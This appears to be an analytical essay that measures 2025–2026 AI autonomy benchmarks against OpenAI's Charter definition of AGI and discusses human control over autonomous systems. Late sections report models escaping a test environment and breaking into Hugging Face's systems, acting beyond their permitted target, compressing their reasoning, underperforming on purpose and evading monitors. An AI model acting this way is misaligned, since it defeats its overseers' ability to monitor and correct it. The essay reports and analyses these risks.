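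Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next models, reporting that neither Claude Opus 5 nor Claude Mythos 5.1 was close to substituting for its researchers and engineers. The *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, describes the model's remaining weaknesses as more modest than those of some earlier models. Its main evidence is Anthropic's own daily use of the model, which outsiders cannot check, and it lists no staff survey.

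In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model is given a recreation of the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The test comes close to what Aschenbrenner meant by learning a job's context, because the model has to navigate a real company's records. It covers much less of the independence he described, because whoever runs the test has already noticed the problem and decided it is worth fixing.

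## What tests of paid work show about autonomy, 2025 to 2026

In the fall of 2025, researchers published two tests of AI on paid work within a few weeks of each other. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat a professional nearly half the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed one project in 40. In both tests, a system gets a single brief and then works without human help, so most of the gap must have causes other than the autonomy described in the Charter's clause.

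### GDPval: tasks that people prepare

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task would take an expert about seven hours.

A task consists of a request, often with reference files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one example in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. Somebody has already decided that the client should get a quote and found the right price list.

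The model does the rest alone, which requires autonomy of execution. Experts in the same occupation then compare its work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. In the first results, covering 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 39.0 percent of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested the effect of giving less help. They cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length by removing advice such as where in the files to find a figure, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. This is better evidence about autonomy than any comparison between GDPval and another test, because the tasks stayed the same and only the human help changed.

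In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-5 a long list of standing instructions to check its work, for example by converting documents to images and looking at them. The share of runs in which it inspected its documents this way rose from 15 to 97 percent. The instructions alone raised the win rate by 5 percentage points, and together with some changes to the supporting software they led to noticeably better results. GPT-5 could already inspect its documents but usually hadn't done so without the instructions. A person can supply this initiative once, in writing, so lacking it is a milder failure of autonomy than needing somebody at every step.

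### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that clients had already paid for (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The index contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations showing their features. Another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. On average, the projects took the freelancers 29 hours and cost about $630, though half took less than 12 hours.

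An agent receives the client's brief, the input files and an instruction not to ask questions. Evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's version. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, earning $1,720 of a possible $143,991. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 percent.

Three generations of OpenAI models have scores on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The later GDPval scores come from Brand and Burnham and from *LLM Benchmark Watch*, and the later Remote Labor Index scores come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

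| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% to 74%, depending on the version | 2.1% to 2.5%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

OpenAI's models went from losing most comparisons on GDPval to winning or tying most of them, but they could still do only a small fraction of the freelance projects.

### Where the gap comes from

Human help during the work cannot explain the gap, because neither test provides any. Brand and Burnham point out that both supply all the relevant information at the start and grade a single set of outputs. By contrast, a freelancer would normally show the client a draft and get comments, and an office worker would ask a colleague.

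Project length may not explain why models score much higher on some tests than on others. Within GDPval, the models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer. APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, also counts against length as the explanation. Its banking, consulting and law tasks take experts only about two hours, yet its top score in February 2026 was 30 percent, compared with 74 percent on GDPval at the time. Its designers deliberately made the tasks hard for models and scattered irrelevant files among the useful ones.

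The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval mainly involves research and writing, and its outputs are typically text, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index has many projects involving video, 3D models and architectural drawings. At launch, the agents' few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for charts. Mazeika and colleagues had also excluded content writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding it was a sensible way to keep the test informative, but it lowers the score, so 2.5 percent is not an estimate of how much remote work AI could do.

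Differences in grading may not explain much of the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. GDPval is if anything stricter, since a usable product that is slightly worse than the expert's counts as a loss. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". On the Remote Labor Index, agents working through a desktop were held back at first because they had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The testers later gave them more time and more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 percent.

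Some of the gap comes from a lack of autonomy, because a worker without a supervisor has to notice their own mistakes. Of the deliverables in the launch tests, 36 percent were incomplete and 18 percent included corrupted files. One agent supplied an 8-second video when the client had ordered 8 minutes, an error that anyone would have noticed on opening the file. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work. However, the most common fault was poor quality, at 46 percent, and a supervisor cannot fix a problem such as a childish drawing just by pointing it out.

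Nobody has published a comparison of how many projects an agent completes alone and how many it completes with a supervisor, which would settle how much each cause contributes. The Center for AI Safety has tried something similar, with a separate AI critic in place of the supervisor. The critic opens each deliverable, compares it with the brief and sends it back for more work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improved results but did not say by how much.

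With the critic, up to 24 hours per project and better software, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent by November 10, almost twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 in second place. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent. In 13 months, the best system went from completing one project in 40 to two in five. Because the critic is not a person, Fable 5.2 and its critic resemble system B, which works from a single brief, on the projects that Fable 5.2 completes.

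### What it costs to check the work

Both tests end when the system submits its work, but a customer who cannot trust the work then has to check it. GDPval includes an estimate of how long this checking takes. The estimate shows how much time supervision can take, but because it comes from graders, it does not record how closely companies supervise the agents they use.

Doing one of the 220 tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, and assessing a model's product took 109. Suppose the professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the task personally if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

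T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the professional's own working time, and w the share of the model's products that are good enough. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, and w was 0.39, so

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

That makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose work was good enough only 12.5 percent of the time, the same method took about 464 minutes, longer than working without AI.

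The formula also shows how much time autonomy would save. If a model were as fast as GPT-5 and its work were always good enough, but somebody still reviewed everything, a task would take 113.5 minutes, which is 3.6 times as fast as a professional. Without the review, it would take 4.5 minutes, or 90 times as fast. An employer would therefore gain far more from being able to skip the review than from any further improvement in the work. This is Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law, applied to measured times.

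Review would probably take less than 109 minutes in an ordinary office. The graders were seeing the task for the first time and had at least two products to compare, whereas a manager would know the background and have only one. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that firms review people's work too, which their calculation omits. But it also omits the cost of catastrophic failures, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Experts rated roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. Since GPT-5 failed on about 61 percent of tasks, roughly 2 in every 100 tasks ended in a catastrophic failure, which is enough to make a careful firm review all of them.

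Some faults take an expert to find. One project in the Remote Labor Index called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent. The Center explains that a judge needs the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. Until AI judges improve, firms that want to check the quality of such work have to pay people who could have done it themselves.

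### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. People often quote the time horizon as if it were a measure of autonomy.

METR hires skilled programmers and security specialists to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and works out a typical time from the successful attempts. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

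p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, T is the 50 percent horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If T is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 2-hour tasks, 50 percent of 8-hour tasks and 25 percent of 24-hour tasks. METR also publishes the 80 percent horizon, which in this example is 2 hours.

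When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours (margin of error 2.7 to 10.4 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The test has become too easy for the newest models. In January 2026 METR (2026) wrote that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert found no later update when it checked in October, so there was still no time horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

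A time horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It still has some connection with autonomy, because a long task usually has more steps at which an unsupervised system can go wrong.

The length of a task is only loosely connected to the autonomy it requires, though. Translating a 300-page novel takes months but little planning, while an editor may decide in one afternoon which novel to buy, with nobody to ask. METR partly addresses this problem by counting only work that people cannot split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task. A typical long task in its set is debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals another fault and the worker has to remember what they have already tried.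 This requires the worker to plan autonomously, but toward a goal that somebody else has specified precisely. The test includes nothing like the editor's decision because METR needs tasks that a computer can score.

METR also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that a two-hour horizon refers to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours; someone who already knows the project would need less time. The measure also doesn't extend easily to other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some lengthy coding and digital art jobs in minutes.

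An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes correctly about 50 percent of the time, so a manager who gives it tasks of that length will get about half of them back wrong. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It could do the reliable third without supervision, but only if the manager knew beforehand which tasks those were.

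### Office work on a computer in 2026

Three tests from 2026 measure whether agents can use ordinary business software. All three include results for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that Brockman said one could reasonably call the first of the "AGI era" (Fortune, 2026).

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Yuan and colleagues, consists of 108 professional tasks done on a desktop computer, such as moving information between several programs. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). Some tasks require information or permission that only the user can give, so an AI model plays the user and answers the agent's questions.

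*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers 55 fields of non-physical work, from option pricing to brain imaging. A team led by a center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote its more than 1,000 tasks with over 250 industry experts. Programs grade the results against hidden reference answers. In June 2026, soon after the test came out, GPT-5.5 led by fully completing 24.0 percent of tasks, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. On the hardest of three levels, the main models and setups averaged below 1 percent.

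The automation company Zapier based its test on how its customers connect their software. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and personnel. The agent gets an assignment and a policy document, and has to find out for itself which functions of each program to use. Some of the records are irrelevant or misleading. The grading program checks only whether the right data ended up in the right places, so the agent can choose its own method. The agent gets no credit for anything that was already correct at the start (*Occamy-1.0*, 2026). The best models scored below 10 percent in April.

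In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0. Its tables did not include GDPval, on which GPT-5.5 had already scored 84.9 percent. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, roughly half as long as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The OSWorld figure is a partial score, which gives credit for steps completed in tasks that the agent did not finish. Partial credit is a good way to track progress and a poor way to judge autonomy. If an agent updates nine customer records out of ten and reports that it has finished, somebody has to find the tenth. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a November 2026 ranking on 122 of the test's tasks, gives both kinds of score:

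| Model | Average score with partial credit | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 77.4% | 45.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.1% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.6% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.4% | 30.3% |

The difference for Astra is 30 points. The gap is similar on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports a partial-credit score of 70.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 on the tasks that work without an internet connection. Snorkel AI lists the same model at 44.3 percent under all-or-nothing scoring, the highest result on that ranking. By the stricter count, the best agents on both tests left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

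Scores from different runs of the same test can differ widely. OpenAI's figure for Astra on Agents' Last Exam falls between Snorkel AI's two figures. On AutomationBench, OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1 percent, but Zapier's run gave it 28.8 percent, according to eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the rise from below 10 to 41.4 percent in five months is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

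An agent may not ask questions on the Remote Labor Index, but in OSWorld 2.0 it sometimes has to. The OSWorld rule is closer to the idea of autonomy that Morris and colleagues and Amodei share, in which a system works alone but consults somebody when necessary. It also fits OpenAI's description of Astra, which says the model asks when an answer could change the outcome and, in OpenAI's coding tool, can continue with other parts of the job while it waits. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions about small matters and waits on important ones. A test could measure how well an agent judges when to ask by counting its questions and having experts decide which were necessary.

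OpenAI published one comparison of its models with and without a supervisor, but the supervisor is software and the test measures harm rather than finished work. OpenAI staff selected computer tasks likely to provoke misbehavior, and a lower score is better. When an automatic reviewer screened the models' actions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 22.0 percent to 4.3 percent, while Astra's fell only from 2.4 percent to 1.8 percent.

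### What no test covers

None of these tests includes physical work. GDPval covers only occupations in which at least 60 percent of the tasks are digital, and Agents' Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index exclude manual labor. This omission matters more for the Charter's economic clause than for autonomy, as it does with a drop-in worker limited to remote jobs.

The tests also include nothing like holding a job for months. The longest task in GDPval took a professional 605 hours, about 15 working weeks, but it had one brief and one final product. Mazeika and colleagues excluded open-ended roles, teamwork and projects that require dealing with a client. A payroll manager has to pay everyone in January, apply a new tax rule in March and deal with a complaint in July about an error from April. In most tests the agent starts afresh with every task, so its mistakes in one task don't affect the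 next.

Small error rates matter much more over a year than in a single task. Suppose an agent gets 95 percent of weekly payrolls exactly right and its errors are independent. The chance of a year without an error is 0.95^52, or about 7 percent. Human clerks make errors too, but they usually find and correct them later, so a fair test would have to measure whether the agent does the same. A test that lasted a real year would take longer than the Remote Labor Index's top score took to rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent, so its results would describe an outdated model. A simulation could run faster, but it would need a realistic year of employees, tax rules and complaints.

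The tests also don't measure whether AI can choose what to do, because a person picked the task in every one. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI got perfect scores, people would still plan, delegate and check the work while AI carried out the tasks. GDPval's shortened requests came closest to testing this choice, but they left out only how to do the work. An evaluator could put an agent in charge of the payroll office and tell it only to keep the office in good order, but would then need a way to grade its decisions about which problems to leave alone.

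## The claim that AGI has arrived and the commitment to human control, 2026

On April 26, 2026, eight years after the Charter, OpenAI published a second statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman does not define AGI. The closest he comes is the phrase "truly general AI", which he wants to put in the hands of as many people as possible. The phrase refers to breadth, but not to independence or paid work. The word "autonomy" appears once, where Altman writes that OpenAI wants to "give our users the autonomy they need".

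OpenAI left the Charter online, so its official definition of AGI is still the one from 2018. But in its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work.

The new principles also depend less on a definition of AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival that gets close to AGI first, so somebody has to decide what AGI is. In *Our principles*, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That passage has no set condition for this cooperation and no promise to stop competing. A day later, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their payments would no longer depend on AGI.

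### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think we're there." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

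He also said, more cautiously, that in a couple of years people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. One of his reasons was that models were solving 100-year-old math problems while also being useful in everyday life. This argument is about intelligence and usefulness, and it doesn't directly address either clause of the Charter's definition.

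A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials.

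Calling AGI a "mission concept" is strange if the term is supposed to have become less binding, because OpenAI's Charter states the mission and defines AGI in the same sentence. A mission concept should therefore include "highly autonomous" and "most economically valuable work". Brockman did not use that definition when asked directly in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. The interviewer suggested that AGI had something to do with continuous learning, and Brockman answered that people have their own definitions and that AGI is "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognize, but it hadn't happened that way.

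Brockman thought the main question was whether a system works as one would expect of "a real AI", meaning one that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its internal parameters or by writing notes to itself. A year earlier, Altman had said that GPT-5 was not AGI because it could not keep learning on its own. A model that adapts by writing notes might meet Brockman's standard but not Altman's, depending on whether Altman would count that as learning.

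Later in the interview Brockman said that with the previous model, Astra or the next one, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". This prediction is about people's opinions, so it could come true without any system meeting the Charter's definition if most people have a lower threshold in mind.

Only days before, Altman had dismissed the term AGI on the Sources podcast. He called it "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", as Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports. The two men did not strictly contradict each other, because a poorly defined term such as "bald" can still clearly apply in some cases. But if the term is irrelevant, there is little reason besides marketing to close a product launch with it.

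Siegler considered AGI a marketing term and complained that Brockman was using it for marketing. He thought that announcing AGI alongside a new product made it seem as if the whole world would change overnight. He wrote that his own computer still couldn't automatically get his mother home from the airport.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, more charitably reads Brockman as making a historical claim rather than reporting a test result. The first smartphone lacked many of the features of today's phones, yet it began the smartphone era. But the first smartphone was already a smartphone, so the comparison holds only if Astra was already AGI, which is the point in dispute.

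Journalists had to supply a definition, and they chose different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, linked to the Charter and quoted its definition in full. Formosa Deportiva used the same wording without "highly". Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy.

### Astra and the autonomy clause

The best case that Astra is AGI concerns the autonomy clause, which Musk had passed over when he claimed that GPT-4 was AGI. Business Standard compared Astra with both parts of the Charter's definition and concluded that it had moved closer to autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model.

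Astra uses ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. Until then, developers usually had to write a separate connector for each program an AI system used. Where a connector was missing, even a capable system could not continue on its own, and a person had to take over. In one demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI reported that Astra could lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return from a wage statement, and finish in 2 minutes 51 seconds a job search that would take a person five hours.

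Brockman told Stratechery that some of the instructions OpenAI's staff had written for its models now made Astra perform worse. Staff had carefully written these "skills" over the year to teach models the right way to do things at the company, but Astra found better methods. By contrast, when Patwardhan and colleagues removed this kind of guidance from GDPval's requests in 2025, GPT-5 did worse. Brockman gave no figures, and his observation was not a controlled experiment. Still, a system that does better without being told how to work is more autonomous in a fairly plain sense.

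ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar. It puts an agent in a small game-like world without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the objective. People solve essentially all of these worlds. With a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored 99.9 percent and needed fewer moves than a typical human tester on 96 percent of the levels. Under the standard conditions, which wipe that reasoning after every move, it scored 62.7 percent. The higher figure is probably the better guide to how Astra does office work, because workers remember their reasoning from one step to the next, and the lower one is better for comparing companies.

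The designers decided in advance what counts as winning, so an agent's discovery of the objective does not show that it has autonomy of ends. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, also warned that the result is not proof of AGI, because the worlds are closed and follow fixed rules.

In computer security, OpenAI applied a condition much like the autonomy clause. Its internal safety framework has a "critical" threshold for models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without step-by-step human guidance", in Fried's words. OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach this threshold. During testing, Astra had found and used two unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's browser. OpenAI can therefore decide whether a system works without human guidance, at least in one field, but it published no such judgment about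 the Charter's definition.

This evidence gives good grounds for calling Astra "highly autonomous" if the phrase means autonomy of execution, but weaker grounds if it means autonomy of planning. Unlike the caretaker's year in charge of a building, the demonstrations lasted only minutes or hours, and people had chosen every task.

### Astra and the economic clause

According to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI posted on launch day, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you". If that were literally true, Astra would be a drop-in remote worker and might well satisfy the economic clause too. But OpenAI's own results contradict the claim, since Astra scored only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

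The launch tables had no score for GDPval. Mint's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra explained* reproduces the "Professional" table, which includes AutomationBench, a general index of intelligence, and tests of computer-aided design, web research, reading sheet music for string quartets, and in-house tasks in design and data science. None of these benchmarks covers work from across the economy, which GDPval tries to do.

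GPT-5.5 had already scored so well on GDPval that the test had little room left to show progress, so the omission of GDPval does not suggest that Astra would have done badly. GPT-5.5's score is better evidence for the economic clause than anything in the table. But it covers mostly digital work that people had prepared, and it counts ties with people as successes, whereas the Charter requires a system to outperform them.

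Scores on the general index fit poorly with the idea that AGI arrived on September 3. Astra scored 61.2, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If the threshold for AGI lay between the two OpenAI scores, Astra would have barely crossed it and Anthropic's model would have been well past it. Brockman's remark that AGI may have arrived with the previous model fits these scores better than his closing line at the briefing does.

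Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI". He saw a major advance in agency and computer use, but no evidence that it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. That seems right. Brockman had set a demanding standard in 2018, when he told Congress that such work included starting companies. At the launch, Altman hoped that Astra would help bring about "a new generation of entrepreneurship", apparently meaning people who would start companies with its help.

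If OpenAI had formally declared that it had AGI, no rival could have got there first, and the Charter's pledge to assist such a rival would no longer have applied. Brockman instead called AGI a spiritual concept, which left the pledge in place without specifying what would trigger it.

### Why a more autonomous model needs more trust

At the briefing, Fried reports, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the more a model can do on its own, the more people must be able to trust it. A user who approves every step has little need to trust the system, because they can stop a bad step before it is carried out. Glaese expected people to delegate more complex work and direct it "at a much higher level", which leaves them fewer chances to catch a bad step. She said OpenAI had therefore taken care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended.

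OpenAI had reason to be careful because some of its models had recently escaped from a closed environment during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July. For the launch, it drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

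That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and a model might fail differently in a new situation. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. According to Business Standard, the model had learned to compress its written reasoning, which leaves less for people or automated monitors to check. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, Astra could sometimes underperform on purpose or evade the monitors, even though it broke its rules less often than Sol.

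These findings have opposite effects on the number of violations that go unnoticed. Suppose an older model breaks its rules in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitors catch 9 of the violations. A newer model breaks its rules in only 4, but the monitors catch 2, so twice as many violations go unnoticed. Those unnoticed violations matter most to a person who directs the work from a distance. The numbers here are invented, and OpenAI's results don't allow the calculation for Astra.

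Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted at the launch that this could limit the company. He said OpenAI would not tolerate a loss of monitoring ability "beyond a certain level", which he did not specify, and had to be willing to slow down or hold back further scaling.

### What OpenAI promised in June and November

Three months before the launch, Altman and Pachocki had written in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They said AI should help people pursue their goals and "not become untethered from them". They described OpenAI's mission as expanding what people can do without replacing "human judgment about what matters".

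In the same statement, OpenAI set itself goals that require a lot of autonomy. It wants to build an automated AI researcher, and it believes internally that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research together with its staff. It also wants to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". By the Charter's definition, that would be a highly autonomous system able to outperform its owner at most paid work, though the word "personal" implies that it would still serve its owner's purposes.

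Altman went further on November 30, when he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two rules for the industry. The first would limit how smart superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become relative to people, though the limits could change over time. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before a model passes each of a series of capability thresholds. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

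They justified the limits by arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities were far beyond what people can understand. Similarly, a patient with a brilliant and honest doctor may agree to every treatment and still have no real say, because the patient cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

The statement does not mention AGI, and the limits it proposes would apply to intelligence and not to autonomy. As a basis for the thresholds, OpenAI favors perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in combination with other evaluations. For a text of n words,

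perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

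Predicting a word requires no action, so perplexity does not measure autonomy. A model used in a chat window, where a person checks every answer, would have the same perplexity as an identical model given a computer, a budget and a month to run a payroll office. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which depend on its internal code.

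OpenAI suggested that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability. This bears more directly on autonomy, because monitoring replaces some of the control people give up when they stop directing each step.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the statement, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." He has a point about the text, which sets no number, lets the limits rise, and leaves open who would enforce them and what governments would do. In OpenAI's favor, the second rule would require developers to demonstrate something before they continue, and OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence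 Control Question* (2026), Altman described the proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### Whether people can control a highly autonomous system

If "highly autonomous" meant autonomy of ends, with a system choosing its own ultimate aims, OpenAI could not keep its commitment to human control. People could control such a system only while it happened to agree with them or while they could still overpower it. OpenAI would also be trying to build what it rejected in June, AI that comes "untethered" from people's goals. The rest of the Charter makes this reading unlikely too.

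OpenAI might still produce such a system unintentionally. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* quotes Pachocki's view that "AI is grown, more than designed", with results that often surprise developers. A system grown this way may end up with aims that nobody chose. Pachocki also wants an aligned AI to act "with love for humanity", and a system that did so might have grounds to refuse an order. It would not have chosen its own ends in Totschnig's sense, because OpenAI would have given it that aim, but it would no longer be simply its user's instrument.

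Autonomy of execution causes much less difficulty. Brockman told Stratechery how OpenAI had used a model to improve the design of its own chip, Jalapeño. With a month left before a deadline, the engineers knew that the model's changes were correct but did not understand all of them. They decided to spend the month getting more changes and read them afterward. Brockman thought this was acceptable because the team had written the design so that it could be verified automatically, but he added that people must still understand the systems they create and feel accountable for them. The engineers kept control of the result without controlling each step. That works wherever checking is reliable and takes much less effort than doing the work, which is true of some engineering but not of most management.

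Autonomy of planning is the hardest kind to reconcile with human control, and OpenAI's automated researcher would need it. The owner of the apartment building keeps control by reading the caretaker's reports and being able to dismiss the caretaker, both of which depend on the owner understanding what is going on. At the speed of OpenAI's job-search example, a system could do 21 five-hour jobs in an hour, or about 105 hours of human work. No owner could read reports on all of it, so control would come to depend on samples, summaries and other AI systems. If the caretaker's plans were also too complicated to follow, the owner would be in the same position as the patient with the brilliant doctor.

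Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AIs that are given fewer rules and left to figure things out are in the end uncontrollable. Brockman called this "the core of the moment" and answered that OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability all as requirements, wants to raise its standards in each together, and can see how to make progress on monitorability. Earlier he had said that human judgment, oversight and control must last forever, which he called a "core invariant". His answer describes how OpenAI intends to proceed but does not explain why control should survive as the systems become more capable, and the difficulty of monitoring Astra suggests that it may not by default.

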